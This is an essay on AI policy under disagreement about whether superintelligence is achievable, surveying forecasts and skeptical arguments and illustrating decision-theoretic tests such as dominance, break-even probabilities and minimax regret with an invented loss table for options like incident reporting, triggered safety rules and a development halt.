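# AI policies that hold up whether or not superintelligence is achievable

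## The disagreement over superintelligence

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence that exceeds the best humans in virtually every cognitive field. (In 2026 the US administration began using "Super Intelligence" as a name for all AI, which is a much broader meaning.) No such system existed in December 2026, but the leading AI companies were openly trying to build one. Governments have to decide what to require of these companies while receiving contradictory forecasts from their advisers.

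On the transformative view, superintelligence is achievable, probably within a decade or two, and would break with the pattern of past technological change. The best-known statement of this view is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and others at the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. On the skeptical view, superintelligence is unachievable, distant or of limited consequence, because bottlenecks outside the AI system constrain its effects. The usual reference is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published the same month.

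When the two groups argue, they tend to shift between three questions: whether superintelligence is possible, when it might come, and how fast it would change the world. The answers are fairly independent. Someone can think superintelligence is possible but not expect it before 2060, or expect it next year but think hospitals will take decades to reorganize around it. The philosopher Dan Williams, in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026), adds that each claim on the transformative side combines a direction with a speed, and that good skeptical arguments mostly challenge the speed.

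### Whether superintelligence is possible

Fewer people deny outright that superintelligence is possible than the tone of the debate suggests. Williams, who leans skeptical, writes that responsible skeptics must not credit human minds with mysterious mechanisms that no machine could replicate.

Narayanan and Kapoor object to the concept of superintelligence. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they argue that intelligence has no single scale on which a mouse, a person and a machine could be placed. They think power, the ability to modify one's environment, is what matters for AI's impact, and that humans gained theirs through tools. Because they consider AI another tool, they compare it with people who are using AI, and they see no useful sense in which AI alone would be more intelligent than those people. They accept that AI capabilities will probably keep rising indefinitely,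 but they expect few real-world tasks to resemble chess, where human limits leave a machine a lot of room to do better. They named geopolitical forecasting and persuasion as tasks on which to test this expectation.

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies with an argument from a joke paper, which uses the same reasoning to prove that no machine can be larger than a human. Size is hard to define in borderline cases, such as comparing a person with a snake forty feet long and six inches wide, but a jumbo jet is still larger than a person. Likewise, nobody can say whether Mozart was smarter than Einstein, but Mozart was smarter than a tree shrew, and anyone who ignored this would predict either one's behavior badly. This seems to answer the charge of incoherence, but it does not refute the separate, empirical claim that people equipped with AI will keep up with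 AI. That claim holds only while the people add something, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves note that in chess a human partner can hardly do better than defer to the machine.

Some skeptics reject the assumption that superintelligence is coming. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, Newport (2026), a computer scientist, writes that nobody knows how to create superintelligent machines or whether they are possible, that building them would require many technical innovations, and that scaling up language models will not be nearly enough. Newport calls the idea of AI improving itself a "rhetorical crutch" that lets companies discuss science fiction without engaging with the technology. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan (2025) treats the supposed inevitability of superintelligence as a story that benefits the people who tell it.

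Anandi Hattiangadi makes a more philosophical version of this argument, which Häggström (2026) quotes at length and disputes in *Against radical skepticism about future technologies*. Hattiangadi calls it baseless to say that AI will probably be smarter than us by 2030, since nobody can specify what operations a machine would have to carry out to build a smarter machine. Häggström replies that by this standard nobody could ever forecast a technology before knowing how to build it. The argument is also weak because engineers already train systems without specifying the operations those systems end up performing. But given Newport's and Hattiangadi's points, anyone who offers a date still needs to explain why superintelligence would arrive that soon, in addition to why it is possible.

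### The case that it comes soon

The view that AI will be transformative relies on automated AI research, in which AI systems develop better AI systems, partly or wholly without people. In this view, a company's models first write most of its code, then run its experiments, then choose which experiments are worth running. Each improved model does more of the research that produces the next one, a loop known as recursive self-improvement. In its 2025 reply, the AI Futures Project expected this loop to begin within two to ten years. The loop doesn't require a sudden jump, since exponential growth is continuous but can still become very steep. The reply compares it to the face of Mount Everest, which is gradual at every millimeter but still dangerous to ski down.

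The loop also doesn't depend on how quickly the wider economy adopts AI. AI companies are lightly regulated, are very good at using AI, and start using their newest models immediately. If slow adoption elsewhere is the main thing limiting AI's effects, that limit is absent inside AI companies, where, on this view, it would matter most.

The forecast dates have shifted. Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which the two camps wrote together in November 2025, gives three *AI 2027* authors' median forecasts for "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything top humans can do, just as well but faster and cheaper. Kokotajlo's median was 2030, Larsen's 2033 and Lifland's 2035. In April 2025 their medians had been 2028, 2031 and 2031, so all three had moved later by November.

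Forecasts shortened again in 2026. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. A company with an automated coder would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. By August the group judged, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), that the world was moving at 70% to 90% of the pace of its scenario. On November 10, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues announced in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that they all now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. At that milestone, a company would prefer automated researchers alone to the world's best human research team working without AI. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

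METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, one of the leading developers. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR reviewed internal performance data, computing use and staff surveys, and interviewed roughly 15 employees. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace, and tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Lifland and colleagues take this to mean that progress is 1.7 times as fast because of AI. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive version of their model had given a figure that high less than a 4% chance.

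The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when the comparison includes models from other companies. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, and that much of the redacted material had several plausible readings. The direction of the finding looks solid, but only in the loose sense that even the low end of the range is an acceleration.

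AI is very probably speeding up research at Anthropic, but nobody outside the company can say by how much. A forecast's date is uncertain if one redacted study of one company shifts it by a year or more.

### The case that the world changes slowly

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument would still hold if AI capabilities arrived considerably sooner than expected, because it concerns what happens after a capability exists. They distinguish three stages, each with its own limits on speed: the invention of AI methods, the development of products, and adoption, in which people and organizations change how they work.

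"AI as Normal Technology" uses electricity as its main precedent for slow economic change. Electric dynamos made little difference to productivity statistics for nearly forty years after Edison's first central generating station, because the gains came only once owners had redesigned whole factories around the production line and changed how they hired and trained workers. The paper also cites an August 2024 survey in which 40% of US adults had used generative AI, but this use came to only between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours.

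The second constraint is slow feedback from the real world. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, taught itself chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars learned through a similar loop of driving, collecting data and improving, but this took over two decades because nobody could let them crash at scale. Learning which drugs and economic policies work also requires experiments on people, and societies limit how fast anyone may run them. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) concludes that many limits on AI's power lie outside AI systems, so a system cannot remove them by improving its own design.

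The AI Futures Project thinks this argument is based on the wrong adopters. Hospitals buy software slowly, but in one study 76% of doctors were already using ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without asking the hospital. The most aggressive users set the pace, and the ones that matter are AI companies, governments and armed forces. A teenager learns to drive in a few months of irregular practice, so the two decades of work on self-driving cars may reflect how inefficiently current AI learns from data. There is no reason to expect that inefficiency to stay fixed.

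The point about driving is strong where the obstacle is learning, but weaker where the obstacle is waiting. A clinical trial, for example, takes years partly because changes in patients' bodies take years. Doctors who consult a chatbot show that use can spread fast, but that is different from changing how a hospital runs. A forecast Kokotajlo wrote in 2021 of what 2026 would look like also offers a little evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor call its technical predictions eerily accurate but note that its predictions about society mostly pointed in the wrong direction, which Kokotajlo conceded.

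The skeptics restated their position in November 2026 in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026). They call advanced AI a transformative general-purpose technology and expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but hold that the pace of AI's effects on society will depend on human and organizational change. They now criticize both people who assume that superintelligence will remove every bottleneck and people who treat existing institutions as fixed and want technology adapted to fit them. If clinical trials delay new medicines, they say, the next question is how to make trials faster. They also plan to measure progress toward recursive self-improvement. They have retreated less than it may seem, since their first essay already compared AI to electricity, but their position is far from Newport's.

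### What AI could do by December 2026

In September 2026 AI found a computer-checked proof that solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem about the equations of fluid flow. In November a mathematician at Anthropic, working with the company's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. Williams lists these alongside thousands of previously unknown security flaws that AI found in widely used software. The length of software task that leading models complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person, has doubled every three to four months since 2024, compared with about every seven months over the whole period since 2019. According to the title of METR's latest capability review (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), "AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly" and getting harder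 to measure.

Most forecasters did not expect this so soon. In Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, but it took only about a year. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored eighteen months of predictions and found that superforecasters (people with an excellent record of forecasting world events) and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had underestimated it somewhat, and company leaders had been only a little too optimistic.

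This hasn't ended the argument because mathematics is the extreme case of a task with checkable answers, where a computer can verify every line. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between such tasks and open-ended ones, where success is a matter of judgment. When they had leading AI agents carry out open-ended AI research and write it up, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers.

The dispute then depends on what kind of task AI research is. Much of it is checkable, since a program can measure whether new code runs faster or a new training method yields a lower error. If those parts account for most of the progress, the loop can run without any judgment about which questions to research. But if progress depends on choosing the right question, we can learn less from the proofs. METR's assessment can't settle this because much of its evidence comes from tasks with clear answers.

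Evidence from Anthropic's own workplace can support either side. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, report that by August interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour that employees worked, and that output per person had risen in coding, sales and contracts. Human attention had become the bottleneck, and even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Skeptics can see this as the bottleneck moving to people, as they predicted, while their opponents can reply that it will last only until people no longer need to read the agents' output.

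### What forecasters expect

Published forecasts range from 2027 to the second half of the century, partly because they come from different people answering different questions. The most careful wording is in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a survey of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters. Sentinel, a forecasting team, asked its members about superintelligence itself. Most participants in the forecasting exercise covered by Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* had some experience in AI, usually five years or less.

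| Who answered | What they were dating | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute: experts, April–May 2026 | A commercial system that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labor | 80% chance before 2100; if so, median 2050 (quartiles 2039 and 2065) |
| The same survey: superforecasters | The same | 80% chance before 2100; if so, median 2047 |
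| Sentinel | AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task, assuming no slowdown and no catastrophe | Median 2039, range 2028 to 2050 |
| Epoch AI: exercise entrants | Unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than workers | Half expected it by 2030, 90% by 2040 |

The institute's 2050 figure is the year in which panelists expect a majority of the panel to agree that such a system exists, if this happens before 2100. Including the 20% chance that it doesn't moves the even-odds date to about 2057, a rough estimate based on straight-line interpolation between the published quartiles. The survey closed in May, before the proofs and METR's assessment.

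Differences in question wording explain less of the spread in forecasts than one might expect. Entrants in Epoch AI's exercise were asked about the broadest milestone, which seems to include physical work, yet they gave the earliest dates. Who is asked apparently matters more, and people who expect AI to arrive soon are more likely to take a job in AI or sign up to forecast it.

On the third question, the institute asked experts how AI in 2040 would rank in technological importance. They gave a 35% chance that it would be a technology of the century, comparable to electricity, and another 35% chance that it would be something bigger (24% for the level of agriculture and 11% for that of the rise of humans). The middle of their forecast is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison, but they also gave real weight to something bigger.

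Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, surveyed Anthropic's staff and the US public. The samples were 10,980 adults and 1,334 employees, according to a Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026). The two groups roughly agreed about what AI can do now, but 39% of adults and 91% of staff said AI will be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Over half of the staff and 5% of US workers expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then. When the researchers ran the answers through Anthropic's economic model, median US growth in 2030 was 5.4% based on the public's answers and 17.1% based on the staff's.

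Employees of an AI company have chosen to work there and have a financial stake in the answer, so the 91% figure is weak evidence about 2030. The more useful finding is that people who expected AI to do more of their own job also expected higher unemployment, and this link was about equally strong in both groups. The public seems to doubt how far capabilities will go, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor accept the capabilities but doubt the consequences, so the same policy may not persuade both kinds of skeptic.

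### Why policy cannot wait for agreement

Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause or substantial slowdown in frontier development, followed by an international agreement, because they think companies are not on track to make a superhuman AI researcher safe. If their 2027 forecast is right, a legislature that waits for proof will have it only once such a system exists, which is too late to pass a law.

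If those who forecast superintelligence are wrong, acting on their forecast would also harm people. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay that drastic interventions designed for uncontrollable superintelligence would make things much worse if AI is a normal technology. Delaying its adoption can lead to deaths, and Kapoor and colleagues give the example of resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers.

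More evidence will help, but it won't settle the disagreement by any predictable date. If a year passes without superintelligence, believers can push their dates back without being proved wrong. Skeptics distinguish tasks with checkable results from other tasks, and they can always put a spectacular new proof in the first group. The forecasts also depend on what governments do. The AI Futures Project's dates assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so a law that slows development would change the outcome being forecast.

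Williams, who doubts the transformative view, concludes that skeptics have no conclusive argument and that the chance of being wrong should weigh heavily in collective decisions. Newport considers superintelligence a fairy tale but still believes that pursuing it can do harm. Both could want some rules now without accepting believers' dates for superintelligence. They would need a robust policy, meaning one that does acceptably well under each forecast that informed people hold, whether or not it is the best under any of them.

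## How to test a policy against opposing forecasts

A legislator who wants a robust policy has to compare the options without first deciding whose forecast is right. But policy analysts often settle on a forecast first, then look for the policy that does best under it. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that this "predict-then-act" approach fails when the future is deeply uncertain, because either people can't agree on the assumptions and nothing happens, or they commit to one set of assumptions and their plan fails when the future turns out differently. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends prioritizing investments that are valuable across scenarios.

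Economists and planners have several ways to test a policy against opposing forecasts, many of them developed in work on climate policy, infrastructure and financial markets. The tests differ mainly in how much people have to agree on before using them.

### An illustrative example

Suppose that either AI stays a normal technology or superintelligence arrives. A government has four options, with the losses shown below for each outcome. The numbers are invented for illustration, and the units are arbitrary.

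| Policy | Loss if AI stays normal | Loss if superintelligence comes |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 100 |
| Incident reporting | 8 | 85 |
| Reporting plus a triggered rule | 10 | 50 |
| Halt development now | 40 | 30 |

Incident reporting requires AI companies to tell the government about serious accidents. In this example, it prevents enough ordinary accidents to lower the normal-world loss from 10 to 8, even after the cost of running it. The triggered rule adds safety duties that begin only once tests show that a model has a specified dangerous ability. If AI stays normal, the duties rarely begin, but companies still pay for the tests, which brings the loss back up to 10. A halt gives up most of AI's benefits and still leaves a loss of 30 if superintelligence is achievable, perhaps because another country continues developing AI.

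### Dominance

The least demanding test needs no probabilities. One policy dominates another if it does at least as well in every future and better in at least one. Writing $C_i(x)$ for the loss from policy $x$ in future $i$, policy $x$ dominates policy $y$ when

$$C_i(x) \le C_i(y) \text{ for every } i, \text{ and } C_i(x) < C_i(y) \text{ for at least one } i.$$

Reporting dominates doing nothing, with losses of 8 against 10 and 85 against 100. The triggered rule also dominates doing nothing, but only weakly, because the two tie if AI stays normal. Anyone who accepts the losses in the table should therefore prefer reporting to doing nothing, whether they are certain that superintelligence is impossible or expect it next year.

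Dominance can't choose among reporting, the triggered rule and a halt, because the policies that lose less if AI stays normal lose more if superintelligence comes. Their losses, in that order, are 8, 10 and 40 in the normal future and 85, 50 and 30 in the other. Dominance also depends heavily on which futures are on the list. Dominitz and Manski (2026), in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, point out that abstract theory gives no guidance on how to draw up this list. If it is too short, some policies look dominated when they aren't, and if it is too long, bad policies survive. Suppose someone adds a future in which hackers steal the government's file of accident reports and use it to attack AI systems. If reporting does worse than doing nothing in that future, it no longer dominates doing nothing, however unlikely the theft is.

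### Expected loss and break-even probabilities

People who are willing to put a probability $p$ on superintelligence can compare average losses. The expected loss of a policy is

$$E(x) = (1-p)\,C_N(x) + p\,C_S(x),$$

where $N$ stands for the normal future and $S$ for superintelligence. This seems to bring back the original problem, since $p$ is exactly what people disagree about. But they often don't need to agree on $p$ itself. If a stricter policy costs $a$ more in the normal future and saves $b$ if superintelligence comes, the two policies have equal expected loss at the break-even probability

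$$p^* = \frac{a}{a+b}.$$

Moving from reporting alone to the triggered rule raises losses by 2 if superintelligence is unachievable and cuts them by 35 if it is achievable, so the triggered rule is better once $p$ exceeds 2/37, or 5.4%. Moving from the triggered rule to a halt raises losses by another 30 in the first case and cuts them by another 20 in the second, so a halt is better only once $p$ exceeds 30/50, or 60%. Two people who put the probability of superintelligence at 10% and 50% should therefore both vote for the triggered rule, despite their very different forecasts.

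The experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey gave a 35% chance that AI in 2040 would rank above electricity in importance. The table covers a different event, but the survey suggests that many informed people's probabilities would fall between the two thresholds if the loss estimates were right.

People outside that range can still find the triggered rule tolerable. Here are the expected losses for someone at 1% and someone at 80%:

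| Policy | Expected loss at 1% | Expected loss at 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10.9 | 82.0 |
| Incident reporting | 8.8 | 69.6 |
| Reporting plus a triggered rule | 10.4 | 42.0 |
| Halt development now | 39.9 | 32.0 |

The skeptic and the believer both rank the triggered rule second. It falls 1.6 points short of the skeptic's first choice and 10 points short of the believer's. Each would lose more than 30 points if the other's first choice were adopted instead of their own. The triggered rule is therefore robust in this example, even though neither thinks it is the best policy.

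### Minimax regret

Some people refuse to assign any probability to superintelligence, which is not unreasonable given how far the published forecasts have moved within a year. A very cautious person might then pick the policy whose worst outcome is least bad, which in the example is the halt, with a worst loss of 40. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a review of the models that economists use for climate policy, describes this approach as often too conservative.

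Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, explain that if one future is a disaster under every policy, the worst-case rule will choose between policies based on tiny differences in that future and ignore large differences in the others.

Regret avoids this. It measures how much worse a policy turns out than the best available policy would have been in the same future:

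$$R_i(x) = C_i(x) - \min_z C_i(z).$$

The minimax regret rule chooses the policy whose largest regret is smallest. The idea also lies behind the term "low-regret", for which the Institute for Progress, a think tank, has proposed criteria in AI policy. In the example, the best achievable loss is 8 if AI stays normal and 30 if superintelligence comes, which gives these regrets:

| Policy | Regret if AI stays normal | Regret if superintelligence comes | Maximum regret |
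|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 2 | 70 | 70 |
| Incident reporting | 0 | 55 | 55 |
| Reporting plus a triggered rule | 2 | 20 | 20 |
| Halt development now | 32 | 0 | 32 |

The regret criterion selects the triggered rule. Regret is a policy's loss minus the lowest loss any policy could achieve, so harms that no policy can prevent do not affect it. If superintelligence caused 1,000 points of extra damage whatever the government did, the table of regrets would stay the same.

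For anyone who does have probabilities, regret adds nothing. Expected regret is

$$\sum_i p_i R_i(x) = \sum_i p_i C_i(x) - \sum_i p_i \min_z C_i(z),$$

and the last term is the same for every policy, so the policy with the lowest expected regret is also the one with the lowest expected loss.

Climate economists use minimax regret for disputes much like this one. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) took 100 model structures from the published literature, found a candidate policy with each, and ranked the candidates by their maximum regret across all 100. In *Minimax-Regret Climate Policy with Deep Uncertainty in Climate Modeling and Intergenerational Discounting*, DeCanio, Manski and Sanstad (2022) also allowed for disagreement about the discount rate, which sets how much less future harm counts than present harm and is partly a moral question.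 Their analysis still gave a usable rate, a relatively low 2% a year.

Minimax regret has a serious flaw, though. Adding an option that it doesn't select can change which option it does select, a problem Anderson and Zachary trace back to the 1950s. Suppose someone proposes confiscating advanced AI chips worldwide, with a loss of 200 if AI stays normal and 10 if superintelligence comes. Only people who put superintelligence above about 89% would prefer this to a halt. But adding the proposal lowers the best achievable loss under superintelligence from 30 to 10, which raises the triggered rule's maximum regret to 40. The halt's maximum regret stays at 32, so minimax regret now selects the halt.

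A campaigner for a halt could therefore win by adding an extreme proposal to the list of options, without ever defending it. Anderson and Zachary worry about the same tactic when firms submit competing projects to a public planner. The break-even probability between the triggered rule and the halt stays at 60% whatever other options are listed, which is a good reason to publish break-even probabilities alongside regrets.

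### Stress-testing over many futures

Two futures with one loss each are too few for a real decision. Robert Lempert and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a US research organization, developed a method called Robust Decision Making, which tests a proposed policy in hundreds or thousands of simulated futures to find where it fails. The participants then revise the policy and test it again. In *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (2025), Lempert argues that analysis built on predictions can undermine trust and lead to worse decisions when experts are sure to be surprised. *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (2025), also by Lempert, presents the method as a way to improve decisions without needing better forecasts.

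An early application compared a carbon tax, a subsidy for clean technology, both together, and neither. The RAND researchers generated 1,611 futures that all fit the economic record from 1950 to 2000 but had mid-century emissions that differed as much as tenfold. The tax alone did best in futures where climate damage was small and new technology spread easily. The combination did best in the rest, and was only slightly worse than the tax where the tax did best. The researchers then used a search algorithm to look for futures that would overturn this conclusion and found none.

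Testing a policy against opposing forecasts shifts the debate to the futures in which the policy fails. A skeptic and a believer in superintelligence can discuss whether those futures are plausible, or whether changing the policy would make it work in them.

The triggered rule in the example could fail because its tests raise false alarms or miss dangerous models. Mengesha notes that false alarms erode a trigger's credibility and create pressure to relax it, while misses let harm build up undetected.

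Suppose false alarms impose duties on harmless models and raise the rule's normal-world loss from 10 to 20. The rule then does worse than doing nothing if AI stays normal, so it no longer dominates that option. The probability above which the rule beats reporting rises from 5.4% to 12/47, or 25.5%. The person who puts that probability at 1% now ranks the rule third, behind doing nothing.

Suppose the tests miss half of all dangerous models, and the rule works no better than reporting for the models they miss. The rule's loss under superintelligence then becomes the average of 50 and 85, or 67.5.

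| Assumption about the tests | Losses (normal / superintelligence) | Probabilities at which the triggered rule is cheapest | Its maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 10 / 50 | 5.4% to 60% | 20 |
| False alarms | 20 / 50 | 25.5% to 50% | 20 |
| Half of dangerous models missed | 10 / 67.5 | 10.3% to 44.4% | 37.5 |
| Both | 20 / 67.5 | None | 37.5 |

If the tests have both faults, nobody should choose the triggered rule, whatever their forecast, because reporting alone has the lowest expected loss when the chance of superintelligence is below about 37%, and a halt has the lowest above that. The rule's value depends at least as much on the quality of the tests as on the chance of superintelligence, and engineers can improve the tests while forecasters still disagree.

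The last column also shows a weakness of minimax regret. False alarms leave the triggered rule's maximum regret at 20, because its largest regret comes from the other future. The rule would remain the minimax-regret choice until its normal-world loss reached 40, the same as for a halt. A skeptic would be right to object to a test whose result stays the same when losses double in the future the skeptic expects.

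### Judging a policy without choosing whose belief is right

Economists face a similar problem when people trade because they hold conflicting beliefs. Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong (2014), in *A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs*, illustrate it with a bet. Joe is 90% sure that a pillow has a natural filling, and Bob is 90% sure that it doesn't. They bet 100 dollars, but they can settle the bet only by cutting the pillow open, and the winner has to buy a new one for 50 dollars. Each expects to gain 35 dollars on average, so both want the bet, but together they end up 50 dollars poorer whoever is right.

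Brunnermeier and colleagues conclude that an outside judge can reject the bet without knowing what is in the pillow. Their criterion considers every belief that is a weighted average of the beliefs people actually hold:

$$\Pi^h = \sum_i h_i \Pi^i, \qquad h_i \ge 0, \quad \sum_i h_i = 1.$$

Here $\Pi^i$ is person $i$'s belief and $h_i$ its weight. One option is "belief-neutral superior" to another if total expected welfare is at least as high under every weighted average of these beliefs, and higher under at least one. With only two futures, the averages are all the probabilities $p$ between the lowest and the highest that anyone holds. Expected loss is linear in $p$, so checking the lowest and highest probabilities is enough.

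If opinions run from 1% to 80% and the tests are accurate, both reporting and the triggered rule beat doing nothing. The criterion can't rank those two, because reporting wins at 1% and the triggered rule wins at 80%. If a government had good grounds to count only probabilities between 10% and 50% as reasonable, the triggered rule would beat every other option. Brunnermeier and colleagues allow the set of reasonable beliefs to grow or shrink when there is outside knowledge about it, but in AI policy most of the argument would then be about whose forecasts to leave out.

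The criterion fits AI imperfectly in other ways too. Brunnermeier and colleagues assume that the judge knows some people's beliefs are distorted, for instance by overconfidence, but AI forecasters may disagree because they started from different, defensible assumptions. The truth may also lie outside the range of everyone's beliefs, and *Robust Social Planning* (2025) develops the approach for a planner who worries about this. When the criterion is inconclusive, Brunnermeier and colleagues advise against intervening in the market, a default that favors one side in a dispute about whether to intervene.

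One of their examples may apply better to AI policy. Drivers can agree on the average accident rate while each believes that the accidents will happen to other people, so nobody wears a seat belt. The criterion then supports a seat-belt law, because the accident rate they agree on means that they can't all be right. AI companies could be in the same position if they agreed on how often the industry has serious accidents but each expected its competitors to have them.

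### When agreement is spurious

Even if skeptics and believers both support a bill, their agreement may not prove that the bill is sound, as Mongin (2015) argues in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, written in 1997. He imagines a poor country deciding whether to build a bridge to a rich neighbor. One group hopes the bridge will bring in enough foreign goods and people to sweep away the old way of life. The other thinks so little will cross it that the old way of life will survive and become slightly more convenient. Both groups want the bridge, but they can't both be right about its effects, and each would be appalled if the other were right.

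*Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) gives the example of two gentlemen who agree to a duel. Each values winning at 1, no duel at 0 and losing at −5, so fighting makes sense only to someone who thinks his chance of winning is above 5/6. Both think so, but their chances can't add up to more than one, so at least one of them must be wrong. Gilboa and colleagues claim only that the gentlemen's agreement can't justify the duel, not that the duel should be banned. Mongin likewise says that spurious unanimity is no argument for the opposite choice.

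An AI licensing law could easily attract supporters who expect opposite results from it. Skeptics might back it as a formality that will reassure the public and speed up adoption, while believers might back it because they expect regulators to refuse licenses and stop development. At least one group will be disappointed and will probably try to repeal or rewrite the law once it finds out. Incident reporting, by contrast, can both help prevent ordinary accidents and give early warning of more dangerous systems, so people can support it for either reason without conflict.

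Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014), in *No‐Betting‐Pareto Dominance*, propose a way to tell these cases apart. Besides unanimous support, they require a single belief that, if everybody held it, would still lead everybody to support the choice. No such belief exists for the duel, whereas any probability meets the requirement for choosing reporting over doing nothing.

Mongin's own tentative standard is harder to meet, because it requires people to agree on which outcomes are likelier and which are better before their agreement on a policy is compelling. People with forecasts of 1% and 80% disagree about which future is likelier, so their agreement doesn't meet it. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) examines a more permissive principle, which respects unanimity whenever people want the same things. Everyone in the example accepts the same losses, so their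 agreement meets this principle. Reporting does better in both futures, so the argument for it doesn't depend on their agreement.

Experts who agree on a probability can all be wrong. In another of Mongin's examples, two people each draw a ball from an urn that contains very few white ones, then say whether the total number of white balls drawn is likely to be even. Each privately draws a white ball, assumes that the other didn't, and answers that an even total is unlikely. An observer who hears both answers can work out that both balls were white, so the total is two. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) calls this problem "complementary ignorance". AI experts often hold evidence that they can't share, such as a company's unpublished test results, so a poll of their conclusions can mislead in the same way. In the urn example, the two people can correct their mistake once they hear each other's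 answers.

### Do the scenarios and losses decide the answer in advance?

One objection to all these tests is that whoever fills in the table controls the result. Anderson and Zachary make this point about minimax rules, saying that planners who use them often replace arbitrary probabilities with an equally arbitrary choice of a few scenarios. They also prove that when a planner sets $n$ continuous quantities, at most $n+1$ scenarios determine the answer, so adding more may not help. If a government were choosing one number, such as the amount of computing power above which a rule applies, at most two scenarios would determine it, however many the analysts had studied.

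The sizes of the losses matter even more. Someone who fears that superintelligence could kill everyone will say that a loss of 100 is far too low next to 10 for a normal future. Multiplying the whole superintelligence column by 100 lowers the probability above which a halt beats the triggered rule from 60% to about 1.5%, and minimax regret also switches to the halt. The moderate-looking result in the example therefore depends on assuming that superintelligence without preparation is ten times, rather than a thousand times, as bad as a normal future without preparation.

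I don't think there is a full answer to this, but some conclusions are less vulnerable than others. Multiplying every loss in a column by the same positive number doesn't change their order, so reporting still dominates doing nothing. To overturn that result, a critic has to argue that reporting does harm in some future, which people can investigate by studying how reporting works. Break-even probabilities change, but anyone can recalculate them with their own losses and see which number caused the disagreement.

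Dominitz and Manski suggest giving each future a degree of membership between 0 and 1, rather than simply including or excluding it. The degree expresses how seriously the decision maker takes that future as a possibility. Unlike probabilities, the degrees needn't add up to one, so taking one future more seriously doesn't mean taking another less seriously. Each regret is then multiplied by its future's degree. In the original example, with the normal future at 1, the triggered rule has the smallest maximum weighted regret if the superintelligence future's degree is above 2/55, or about 0.04.

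They also add a "none of the above" future to cover possibilities nobody has thought of. The decision maker assigns it no probability but sets limits on how good or bad each policy could be in it. Setting those limits still takes judgment, so part of the analysis remains arbitrary, but that part is smaller and easier to see.

### Four questions for every instrument

Real policies don't come with reliable loss figures, so an honest comparison has to be rougher than the example. Four questions cover most of what the tests need:

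1. **What does it do if the skeptics are right?** This is the first column of the table. A policy that prevents ordinary accidents or fraud has some value here, and one that only prepares for superintelligence is a pure cost.
2. **What does it do if they are wrong?** A policy can be cheap and popular and still make almost no difference if superintelligence comes, as reporting alone does in the example.
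3. **What does it cost when it is mistaken?** This covers regret in both futures, as well as errors such as false alarms and missed dangers, which may matter more than the forecast.
4. **Does it yield evidence or keep options open?** The tables leave this out, because they treat the choice as a single decision. Anderson and Zachary make the same simplification, while noting that real decisions can restrict or open up later ones.

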